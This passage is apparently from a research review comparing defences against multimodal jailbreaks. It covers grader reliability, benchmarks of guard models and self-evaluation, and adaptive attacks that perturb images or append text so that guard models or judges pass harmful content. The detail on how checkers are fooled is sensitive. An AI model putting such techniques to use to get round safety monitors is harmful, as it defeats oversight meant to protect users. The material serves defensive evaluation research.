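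Papers disagree partly because their definitions differ. *SoK*, *MMJailBench* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) all rate harmfulness on a five-point scale, but *SoK* counts only a 5 as a successful attack, *MMJailBench* counts a 4 or 5, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a 3 or higher. They also describe the levels differently, so their attack success rates (ASRs) can't be compared.

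Graders also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses to harmful text requests, taken from many attacks and models. People judged about 45% of the responses harmful. We can calculate the success rate each grader would have produced from the precision and recall Gao reports.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
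|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier is a model trained for this job, and the others are small general models with a short instruction. Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision, which removes the false successes. For the classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives just under 8%, because the real problem is the harmful answers it missed. The full correction is

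$$\text{ASR}_{\text{true}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

It needs human labels for answers the grader called harmless as well as those it called harmful. It also works only if the grader behaves the same way on the new responses, which is doubtful. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and found that graders' accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one grader's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. They labelled only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so graders should do better on a full set of responses than these figures suggest.

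High overall agreement between graders is little assurance that they will report similar attack success rates. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 responses to eight graders and got success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. The responses came from text jailbreaks that need no access to model weights and have no limit on wording. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B labelled no responses as successful attacks, while the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the responses, because most were refusals and both graders labelled them as such.

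The graders had to choose one of four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 of the 128 successes "evasion" and the other 32 "refusal". Many of the attacks had presented the request as fiction or history, and the instructions listed fiction and general overviews as signs of evasion, so the small graders probably reacted to the style. Bin Safi suggests printing how many times each grader used each label. A reader who saw a column with 180 evasions and no compliance would know to look at the answers. Dropping the three worst graders narrowed the gap on the first set from about 25-fold to twofold.

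An attack can also appear to succeed when the model's answer is neither a refusal nor harmful. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, again with no access to weights. The ASR was 96.0% when measured by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found gaps even between two model graders, of up to 40 points on its main attack and up to 58 across everything it tested. It used black-box text attacks with up to 100 tries and no limit on wording.

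More structured grading seems to improve accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods on the same human-labelled answers. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of another. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, matched 85.5% of the labels on the second set, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. A grader that never reported a success would have matched 78%, since only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were successful attacks.

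A grader that resembles the defence causes a subtler error. In the invented system, the checker missed 8 harmful answers. Suppose the grader comes from the same model family and misses 6 of them for the same reason. The measured ASR is then 2%. Without the checker, the same grader would miss those 6 out of 40 harmful answers, and the measured ASR would be 34%. The defence then appears to cut successful attacks by 94%, when the true reduction is 80%.

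It is unclear how large this effect is in practice, but graders do make some of the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that a grader was wrong more often than usual on responses that all the other graders had got wrong. In one case, its accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Voting among several graders therefore doesn't solve the problem. It is safer to use a grader unrelated to both the checker and the protected model, and to have people label a sample of the answers that got through.

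*MMJailBench* used GPT-5 to grade every response, including its own, and GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the 16 models. On the answers that human experts also checked, GPT-5's grades gave an overall ASR within 0.3 points of theirs. That makes a large general bias unlikely, but the published comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 graded its own answers as accurately as those of the other models.

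## Which approach catches more on the same test sets

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own safeguard on inputs they chose, so it is hard to compare a guard model in one study with self-evaluation in another. A few studies have run different kinds of checker on the same inputs. The largest is the benchmark *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026).

### Fifteen checkers, one set of inputs

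Wang and colleagues collected 183,977 samples of text, images, audio and video from 37 existing datasets. About 22% are harmless, and more than half are jailbreaks of 22 kinds. The jailbreaks have no overall limit on wording, images or sound. Some of their creators used a model's weights to make them, but none designed them to attack the checkers in this test.

The team compared seven general multimodal models with eight dedicated guardrails. The general models had no extra training for this task, only an instruction to classify each input as safe or unsafe. All fifteen checked only the inputs, not the answers to them.

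Each checker received scores out of 100 for safety, usefulness and reliability. Safety is the checker's average F1 or recall on unsafe inputs, and usefulness is its accuracy on harmless questions from ordinary tests. Reliability is 100 minus the false positive rate on two sets of harmless inputs designed to expose verdicts made for bad reasons. The "look-alike" set pairs harmless pictures, sounds and videos with instructions worded like those in well-known jailbreak datasets. The "blanked" set contains unsafe inputs whose harmful content was replaced with a blank picture or video, a silent clip or a meaningless repeated word.

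The table splits safety and reliability into their two parts. It also includes one guard model from the paper's additional results, the tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Checker | Ordinary unsafe inputs | Jailbreaks | Usefulness | Look-alikes | Blanked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | | | | |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 100 |
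| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 79.3 | 67.7 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 94.8 | 65.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 83.8 | 76.8 | 34.5 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| **Dedicated guardrails** | | | | | |
| OmniGuard-7B | 73.6 | 60.6 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 90.1 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 50.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, tuned | 79.4 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 30.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, tuned | 85.4 | 88.9 | 95.0 | 65.3 | 87.0 |
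| MultiGuard | 71.8 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 29.7 | 23.1 |

Two general models not trained as moderators had the highest overall scores, calculated as the geometric mean of safety, usefulness and reliability. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 91.9 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 87.6, ahead of OmniGuard-7B at 86.0. But MiMo has 311 billion parameters and OmniGuard-7B has 7 billion, so the ranking reflects size as well as approach. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has a respectable safety score only because it flags nearly everything, including 93% of the ordinary questions about pictures.

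### Five checkers built on one model

Five of the checkers in the table start from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so size cannot explain the differences between them. None of the four that involved further training beat the original model in every column. OmniGuard-7B rarely flagged look-alikes but caught fewer jailbreaks than the original. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught more, but it wrongly flagged 21% of ordinary questions about pictures and 47% of those about videos. The version Wang and colleagues tuned themselves was excellent at catching jailbreaks but flagged 88% of the look-alikes with pictures.

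On VLGuard, which has both safe and unsafe images, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.58 for OmniGuard-7B and 0.88 for the untrained model. This is surprising because OmniGuard's developers had found that training improved its scores on every kind of input. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same instruction and list of ten risk categories, which may differ from those used to train OmniGuard, and this may explain its lower score. If so, an operator who writes a new policy for a guard model could lose some of the benefit of its training.

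MultiGuard is the only checker in the comparison that reads internal states, using a small classifier trained on them. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and it flagged essentially every FigStep and MM-SafetyBench sample. It also flagged 79% of the inputs whose picture had been blanked and 84% of the look-alikes with pictures, which suggests that the classifier had learned what jailbreak datasets look like. Its usefulness score does not reflect this, because ordinary test questions look nothing like jailbreaks. These results cover one rebuilt method, and the comparison does not include HiddenDetect, SASA or FlowGuard.

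Tuning had a similar side effect on larger models. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on 9,426 examples, which raised its jailbreak score by 21 points and lowered its look-alike score by 16. Some of the gain must come from familiarity, since the training examples include other samples from several of the test datasets. But recall also rose from 21% to 63% on MML, a set of encoded requests that was not in the training data.

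A high false positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks means that the checker relies partly on wording, which an attacker can change. The rate does not predict the share of users a service would turn away, because users seldom write prompts like those in a jailbreak dataset.

### Hidden and encoded harm

The checkers did worst when the harm was spread across the input or disguised. In SIUO, only the combination of image and text is unsafe. VLSBench pairs an unsafe image with harmless text. CipherChat encodes harmful text, and MML puts encoded text in an image. The table gives recall in percent.

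| Checker | SIUO | VLSBench | CipherChat | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the fifteen | 39 | 63 | 41 | 43 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58 | 80 | 99 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29 | 46 | 0 | 13 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8 | 71 | 0 | 9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| MultiGuard | 51 | 45 | 75 | 100 |

To recognise an encoded request as harmful, a checker has to decode it or treat encoding itself as suspicious. The two large general models could probably decode most of these requests. Weak models have some protection, because a model that cannot decode a request cannot follow it either. Jia and colleagues used MML, an attack that needs no access to weights and has no limit on the image, and the ASR was 0.3% against DeepSeek-VL2 and 56.6% against GPT-4o. It is therefore dangerous to protect a strong model with a small guard model. Self-evaluation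 has an advantage here, because a model that checks its own inputs can decode any encoded request it is able to answer.

Nearly all the models did poorly on video. MiMo caught 65% of unsafe videos that had no text or sound, while OmniGuard-7B caught 26% and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8%, even though the training data for both guard models included video.

### An earlier comparison on pictures alone

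*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight older systems on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures that the researchers had labelled by hand. Five were conventional image classifiers, small networks that classify a picture without any text. The other three, GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, were general vision-language models.

GPT-4V did best overall and covered all 11 categories of harm, while some of the classifiers covered only one or two. On sexual images, its F1 score was 0.847, compared with 0.785 for the best conventional classifier. On hateful images, the classifier Q16 had a higher F1 score than GPT-4V (0.533 against 0.423). GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images than Q16 (14.4% against 30.6%) but wrongly flagged far more harmless ones (42.5% against 16.6%), so the better choice depends on which error the operator most wants to avoid.

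The team then fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled pictures. On held-out pictures from the same collection, it scored 0.844 and GPT-4V scored 0.717. Across six datasets combined, the scores were 0.836 and 0.830. Fine-tuning made a 7-billion-parameter model competitive with a large commercial one, but it lost much of its lead on unfamiliar data.

Qu and colleagues also attacked the open checkers directly, using each checker's weights and changing each pixel by up to 1% of its range. PGD, a standard attack method, left the conventional classifiers with almost no correct verdicts, while LLaVA, a general model, still classified 71.2% of the real-world pictures correctly without fine-tuning. Another method with the same pixel limit, DeepFool, cut LLaVA's figure to 45.8%. PGD had evidently not found the worst available changes, so 71.2% overstates LLaVA's robustness and its advantage over the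 conventional classifiers.

### How JailGuard and CIDER work

None of these tests had a protected model behind the checker. Two other benchmarks did, and both include JailGuard and CIDER, which detect attacks by changing the input and measuring the effect.

*JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a detector that makes several altered copies of an input, for example by rotating the picture. It sends each copy to the protected model and flags the input as an attack if the answers differ in meaning by more than a threshold. This works when the alteration breaks the jailbreak in some copies, so the model refuses those and answers the rest. If the model never refuses, the answers are all alike and the detector misses the attack. Although JailGuard is a separate module, it inherits the protected model's weaknesses much as self-evaluation does.

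Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed CIDER for adversarial perturbations. They had found that a perturbed image is closer in meaning to a harmful request than a clean image is, and that removing noise from the picture reduces this closeness. CIDER therefore encodes the text and the image, denoises the image in steps, and flags the input if

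$$\langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{original}} \rangle - \langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}} \rangle > \tau$$

at any step. The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. With an invented threshold of 0.05, an image whose similarity to the text drops from 0.30 to 0.22 is flagged, and one that goes from 0.20 to 0.19 is not.

CIDER caught 79.7% of 800 attacks that paired harmful requests with images computed using a model's weights, with no stated limit on how much the images could be altered. This rate is the same whichever model CIDER protects, because CIDER does not use that model to detect attacks. JailGuard caught 32.3% when it protected InstructBLIP and 94.0% when it protected GPT-4V.

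*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu et al., 2025) tested both detectors, CIDER and JailGuard, on six older open models. Two of its authors had also worked on CIDER. In one set of attacks, the attacker had the weights of a different open model, could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and relied on the images made with that model also working on the tested models. CIDER cut the average attack success rate for this set from 36.5% to 4.3%, and JailGuard cut it to 24.1%.

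Both detectors made the models less useful. Qwen-VL's score on MM-Vet, the test of visual reasoning, fell from 0.49 to 0.25 with JailGuard and 0.29 with CIDER. The drop with CIDER is much larger than its threshold would suggest, since Xu and colleagues set the threshold to let 95% of clean images through. But they set it using clean images paired with unrelated harmful requests. In an ordinary question about a photo, the text and the picture match, so denoising has more similarity to remove, which may be why CIDER flagged so many normal inputs.

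### Self-evaluation against detectors on GPT-4o

OmniSafeBench-MM, from December 2025, covers 13 attacks and 15 defences and is the most direct comparison of ECSO with external detectors. Jia and colleagues score each answer in three parts. Harmfulness ($H$, 1 to 10) is the severity of what the answer would help somebody do. Alignment ($A$, 1 to 5) measures how far the answer does what the user asked, and detail ($D$, 1 to 5) measures how specific it is. An attack succeeds only if

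$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3.$$

An answer with scores of 8, 4 and 2 would therefore count as a failed attack because, although it is very harmful and does what the user asked, it is too vague to use. This avoids counting unusable answers as successful attacks, but it also lets a defence improve its figures just by making answers vaguer.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o, in percent. All four attacks work without access to the model's weights and set no limit on how much the image can be changed. CS-DJ distracts the model with a busy image, and HIMRD splits the harmful intent between the image and the text.

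| Defence | What it reads | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| JailGuard | Answers to altered inputs | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 |
| CIDER | Request | 3.2 | 9.2 | 55.5 | 10.1 |
| LlavaGuard | Request | 21.4 | 9.2 | 56.3 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Request | 21.6 | 9.4 | 55.7 | 1.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Request | 19.1 | 8.5 | 55.6 | 3.0 |
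| ECSO | Request and answer | 13.2 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 18.4 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| MLLM-Protector | Answer | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Averaged over the four attacks, ECSO lowers the ASR from 25.5% to 13.7%, a larger drop than any of the five detectors listed above it achieves. The difference is largest on MML, where ECSO halves the rate and those five barely change it.

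Self-evaluation does not account for all of that. Jia and colleagues list ECSO among the defences that process the input, but it checks the model's answer, where an encoded request has usually become plain harmful text. Llama Guard 3, an external detector that also checks the answer, averages 13.6%, within a tenth of a point of ECSO. MLLM-Protector averages 5.9%, but this comparison contains only attacks, so it does not show how many harmless answers MLLM-Protector would have rewritten. On these figures, checking the answer matters more than whether the model itself or an external detector does the checking.

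JailGuard and CIDER did best on CS-DJ. CIDER's result is odd because the attack uses no computed noise, but a crowded image probably changes a lot when a program denoises or rotates it. Given the false alarms in Weng and colleagues' tests, the two detectors may have flagged the images for being unusual rather than harmful. Llama Guard 4 easily caught the split requests of HIMRD, even though the checkers in Omni-UBench did poorly on the split inputs of SIUO. Each half of a SIUO input is harmless by design, while an attacker who splits a harmful request may leave traces of it in one half.

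### A trained detector against one line of instructions

The simplest alternative to a detector is a safety prompt, a sentence telling the model to refuse anything harmful, placed before the user's question. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared such a prompt with MLLM-Protector on LLaVA, using those of its images that combine a generated picture with written key words. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the images can show anything.

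A safety prompt is similar to self-evaluation because it relies on the model's own judgement, but the model outputs no separate verdict, and no second copy of it checks the request or the answer. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Category | No defence | MLLM-Protector | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.32 | 0.00 | 5.15 |
| Hate speech | 47.85 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
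| Malware | 70.45 | 9.09 | 6.82 |
| Physical harm | 62.50 | 10.42 | 4.86 |
| Economic harm | 15.57 | 11.36 | 0.00 |
| Fraud | 66.88 | 7.79 | 5.84 |
| Pornography | 53.21 | 42.20 | 11.93 |
| Political lobbying | 96.73 | 24.18 | 30.07 |
| Privacy | 51.08 | 16.55 | 2.88 |
| Legal opinion | 96.92 | 31.54 | 33.85 |
| Financial advice | 100.00 | 78.44 | 44.91 |
| Health consultation | 100.00 | 75.38 | 25.69 |
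| Government decisions | 99.33 | 29.53 | 46.98 |
| Average | 72.14 | 26.11 | 17.08 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompt is better than the detector and that the most effective defence is to activate a model's own ability to spot malicious requests. But nearly all of the prompt's lead comes from the pornography, financial advice and health consultation categories. Over the other ten, the detector averages 14.4% and the prompt 14.0%.

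The grading rules explain much of the gap on advice. An answer about money or health counts as safe only if the model says it isn't qualified and adds a warning, so ordinary health advice without a disclaimer counts as a successful attack. A detector trained to recognise harmful answers is unlikely to flag it. The detector also did badly on pornography, but the grading rules don't explain that result.

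The prompt was also much less effective on the other models Liu and colleagues tested, which they attributed to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions. Later prompts have also had uneven results. In Jia and colleagues' tests of the same ready-made attacks, AdaShield cut the ASR on GPT-4o to 1.3% for FigStep but only to 37.9% for MML.

### Being a good moderator and catching your own mistakes

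Wang and colleagues never had the models answer the requests in Omni-UBench, so their results don't show that a strong general model could guard itself. Self-evaluation matters most on inputs that have just misled the model, and a model could recognise 90% of jailbreaks in general while missing most of the ones that mislead it.

The existing figures do set some limits. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share $m$ of attacks and, when asked to moderate the same attacks, misses a share $q$. Even if every miss is an attack that also succeeded, the model must still recognise at least

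$$\frac{m-q}{m}$$

of the attacks that misled it. Gemini-2.5-Flash missed 7% of MML inputs as a moderator, and Jia and colleagues measured an ASR of 50.7% when they used MML against it. If both figures held for one set of inputs, the model would recognise at least 86% of the attacks that had worked on it. For attacks in the style of MM-SafetyBench, with 15% missed and an ASR of 24.2%, the guarantee is only 38%. The two benchmarks use different harmful requests, so these are rough estimates.

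The *VoxSafeBench* result for Gemini-3-Flash avoids that problem, because the model answered and classified the same text jailbreaks. By the same calculation, it recognised at least 74% of the jailbreaks it had not refused, though some of its answers to them may have been harmless. The calculation gives no assurance for a small model such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which missed 87% of MML inputs. Those missed inputs could include every attack that works on it.

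These comparisons provide indirect evidence that strong models can recognise many of the ready-made attacks that mislead them. A direct test would collect only the inputs that made the model give a harmful answer, then give them to a fresh copy of the model and to an external detector.

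## What happens when the attack is aimed at the checker

The attackers in those benchmarks tried to mislead only the protected model. An attacker who knows about the checker can also target it directly, and how well that works depends a good deal on what the checker takes as input.

Let $x$ be everything the user sends and $F(x)$ the protected model's answer. An input check evaluates $x$, which the attacker controls completely. An output check that uses only the answer evaluates $F(x)$, which the attacker can influence only through the model. To beat it, the attacker needs an $x$ for which $F(x)$ is harmful but the check rates it safe. Many output checks also use the request, so they evaluate the pair $(x, F(x))$, which includes the attacker's own text and images.

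### Meta's attacks on its own guard model

Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision both as an input check and as an output check. With full access to its weights, they computed changes to the image, or a string of text to append, that made a "safe" verdict more likely. They set no limit on how odd the added text could look. They ran the image attacks on 100 harmful conversations with pictures and the text attacks on another 100 without. The table gives the percentage of harmful items that the guard model passed as safe.

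| What the guard model judged | What the attacker changed | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Image, up to 8/255 per pixel | 21 | 70 |
| Request | Image, no limit | 21 | 82 |
| Answer | Image, up to 8/255 per pixel | 6 | 22 |
| Answer | Image, no limit | 6 | 27 |
| Request | Text added to the request | 4 | 72 |
| Answer | Text added to the request | 16 | 30 |
| Answer | Text added to the answer | 16 | 75 |

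When the guard model checked inputs, a change to the picture that most people would not notice got 70% of the harmful requests past it. It was much more robust when it checked answers, even though it still received the attacked image or text along with them. Its verdict on an answer seems to depend mainly on the answer itself.

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that exposure matters, because they used the same guard model, task and conversations and differed only in where the text was added. Judging answers evidently doesn't make the model harder to fool. It is protected because an attacker can't normally add text to the answer it judges.

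Getting such text into an answer is difficult, because the attacker has to make the protected model both answer harmfully and output a string that misleads the guard model. A real attacker would usually have to do this without the finished answer that Chi and colleagues worked from. Still, Brown and colleagues did get text models to include text aimed at their judge.

These figures are miss rates for the guard model alone, not attack success rates. A real attack must get past the guard and also draw a harmful answer from the protected model, but the tests included no protected model. However, the image search may have been too coarse to find the most effective small changes. Its step size was 0.1, or about 26/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, which is more than three times the smallest budget. A finer search might raise the 22% figure.

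Chi and colleagues advise operators to check both requests and answers, and to restrict images or add a text-only check where safety is critical. They also suggest training the guard model on attacked examples (adversarial training) and filtering for unnatural-looking text, though they expect more sophisticated attacks to get past the filter. They report no tests of these measures. They exclude attacks that make the guard model flag harmless conversations, which they didn't consider a useful goal, but *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies such attacks on multimodal guardrails.

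### What a checker loses by not reading the request

If attackers reach the checker through the request, a developer could withhold the request from the checker, as MLLM-Protector does. An image attack like Meta's would then have no direct effect on the checker.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on safeguards for language models, replaces the input check with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This helps when an attacker gets the model to answer in coded language or to substitute innocent words for dangerous ones. The answer may then look harmless by itself, but the request often reveals the code. Brown and colleagues' results also support this approach, since far fewer of their attacks on the evaluator succeeded when it could also read the request.

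A request can contain both an attack on the checker and evidence against the attacker. Which matters more probably depends on the attacker's access. Someone who has downloaded the guard model can compute an image or string that exploits the checker's exposure to the request, as Meta did. Someone who can only send queries may find it easier to disguise the answer, and a checker that reads only the answer is weakest against that. An operator could run one checker that reads the whole exchange and one that reads only the answer, and block the answer if either flags it, but would then get the false alarms of both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions this combination as an option but uses the exchange classifier alone because it is simpler.

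An activation-based detector that runs before the model answers is still exposed to attack, because it reads numbers the model computes from the attacker's input. Of the detectors of this kind described earlier, only FlowGuard was tested against an adaptive attack.

### A detector that decides when to step in

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, September 2026) reports the detector test closest to a real deployment. The test includes the model that the detector protects, so it measures harmful answers from the model rather than attacks the detector missed. The jailbreaks fill the prompt with examples of harmful requests being answered, which makes the model more likely to answer the next one.

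The defence uses a small external detector built on CLIP. It gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and the system compares the score with two thresholds:

- **Below the lower threshold**, the input goes to the protected model unchanged.
- **Between the two**, the system adds five harmless example exchanges before the model answers, to counteract the attacker's examples.
- **Above the upper threshold**, the system refuses.

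The detector looked accurate in ordinary conditions, missing 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagging 2.4% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. But its training set combined 520 harmful requests written by GPT-5 with 520 ordinary questions about photos, so it could have learned to tell them apart by style as much as by harm.

Zhang and colleagues then had the attacker adjust each input to lower the detector's score while keeping the jailbreak effective. They describe this attacker as black-box and give no limit on the number of queries. The table shows attack success rates (%) for image attacks on Qwen3-VL-4B. The budgets are presumably out of 255, as elsewhere in the paper.

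| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 63.92 |
| Defence, attacker ignores the detector | 31.57 |
| Attacker targets the detector, budget 2 | 39.73 |
| Budget 4 | 46.72 |
| Budget 8 | 53.61 |
| Budget 16 | 59.11 |
| Budget 16, hardened detector | 51.49 |

The defence cut the attack success rate by 32 points when the attacker ignored the detector, but by only about 5 when the attacker used the largest budget, a loss of about 85% of the protection. The paper describes this as degrading gracefully, which seems generous. Hardening the detector brought the reduction back up to about 12 points. The paper doesn't give the hardened detector's false positive rate, so it's unclear whether the improvement came with more false alarms.

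The comparison with the undefended model may slightly understate how much the defence helps. The attack that ignores the detector already changes pixels by up to 16/255, and the budgets in the table seem to be for further changes on top of that. With images altered by up to 32/255, the undefended model's ASR was 69.84%, and the defence still removes about 11 points from that figure. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B kept more of its protection. Its ASR was 57.65% without the defence and 25.61% with it, rising to 46.80% at the largest budget.

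The design helps explain the collapse. On Qwen3-VL-8B, about three quarters of the harmful image inputs scored between the two thresholds, and adding the harmless examples helped more than refusing. An attacker who lowers the score slightly further, below the lower threshold, avoids both. Both responses depend on one small detector, and the attacker supplies all of its input.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO, the self-evaluation method that answers again without the picture. Under ordinary attack, the 4-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 38.60% with ECSO, the second lowest after their own defence. However, they aimed the stronger attack only at their own detector, so the order could be different against an attacker who knows which defence is running.

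### General models as judges of images

If a small detector is easy to manipulate, a large general model might be a more robust judge. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (June 2026), using an evaluation framework called RobustMLLMJudge. The framework covers judges that rate the quality of generated pictures and judges that rate their safety, but only the safety results are relevant here.

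The safety judges were two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each used in three ways. Some judges used the probability the model assigned to a yes-or-no answer about the image. One split a safety policy into smaller questions and combined the results. The rest asked the model for a rating. Every method produced a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means safe.

The attacker had the judge's weights and could change each pixel by up to 8/255, but could not alter the question. The most effective attack made the judge treat an unsafe image much as it would a harmless scene. The table gives the average scores for 750 unsafe images before and after that attack. A good judge should give these images low scores.

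| Method of judging | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no probability, several questions | 40.1 → 64.8 | 32.1 → 60.2 |
| Yes-or-no probability, one question | 62.3 → 83.4 | 46.5 → 86.2 |
| Policy split into smaller questions | 59.6 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 98.7 |
| Rating, short instruction | 78.1 → 80.3 | 27.9 → 83.3 |
| Rating, detailed policy | 71.3 → 77.2 | 11.2 → 54.9 |

Qwen's scores rose sharply under every method. With the short instruction, it went from rating the images as mostly unsafe to mostly safe. Random noise moved that score only to 33.1, so an arbitrary disturbance was not enough to cause the change. LLaVA looks more robust in some rows, but it had rated the unsafe images as fairly safe before the attack, so its scores had less room to rise. When the policy was split into smaller questions, ordinary blurring raised LLaVA's score more than the computed attack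 did.

The same set of attacked images raised the scores under all five methods. The attack doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question, so an operator would gain little by keeping the question secret or rephrasing it.

Models with specialised safety training were vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues tested the images on two safety evaluators, PerspectiveVision, which is built on LLaVA, and LLaVA-Reward, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL. The average safety score rose from 26.5 to 60.7 on PerspectiveVision and from 34.8 to 61.7 on LLaVA-Reward. The attacker had computed the images on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and did not need the evaluators' own weights. If a company fine-tunes a public model into a guard model, keeping the new weights private may therefore protect it less than the company expects.

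The evidence on closed models is much weaker. The team tested them only on the quality-rating task, where images computed on Qwen2.5-VL raised GPT-5's scores by at most 0.7 points out of 100. A shift that small would hardly ever change a decision, though the paper counts it as successful deception. The team did not test whether the images would change GPT-5's safety verdicts.

The results suggest that self-evaluation is vulnerable when a model checks its inputs. A model that decides whether an incoming picture is safe does the same job as these judges. If its weights are public, an attacker can shift its verdict by altering the picture in ways that are hard to see, much as Meta did with a trained guard model.

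The study doesn't test self-evaluation. Its judges rated images without a user's question, and they never rated an answer, whether their own or another model's. The attacker also didn't have to get a harmful answer out of the judge. That second goal could matter a lot when the same model answers the user and checks for safety. If a computed change makes the model treat a dangerous image as harmless, the model may also lose the dangerous details it needs for its answer. This wouldn't protect the model when the harmful content is in the typed text. The results are also average scores with no threshold, so they don't show how many unsafe images a service would have let through.

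### Re-reading an answer in a fresh context

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) reports the best recent test of a model judging its own answers, though it covers only text. The defence has two layers. The input layer marks off the user's message as data to work on, not instructions to follow, and adds a safety reminder after it. Once the model has answered, the output layer has the same model review the answer for harm in a new conversation containing only the answer and the review instruction. If the model finds harm, the user gets a refusal.

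This is the idea behind LLM Self Defense, with a more persistent attacker.

An earlier version of the defence also had a gate, much like the one Zhang and colleagues used. A classifier scored each request, and only those it rated as risky got the extra protection. It let 116 of 300 harmful requests through without it, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The team removed the gate and applied both layers to every request.

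The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. In the fixed test, each request got one attempt. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the attacks in ordinary language and had up to ten attempts at each request, reading the replies as it went. It had no access to the weights and no limit on wording. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The self-reminder and the data marking ("spotlighting") are the two parts of the input layer, each used alone.

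| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Both, plus answer check | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

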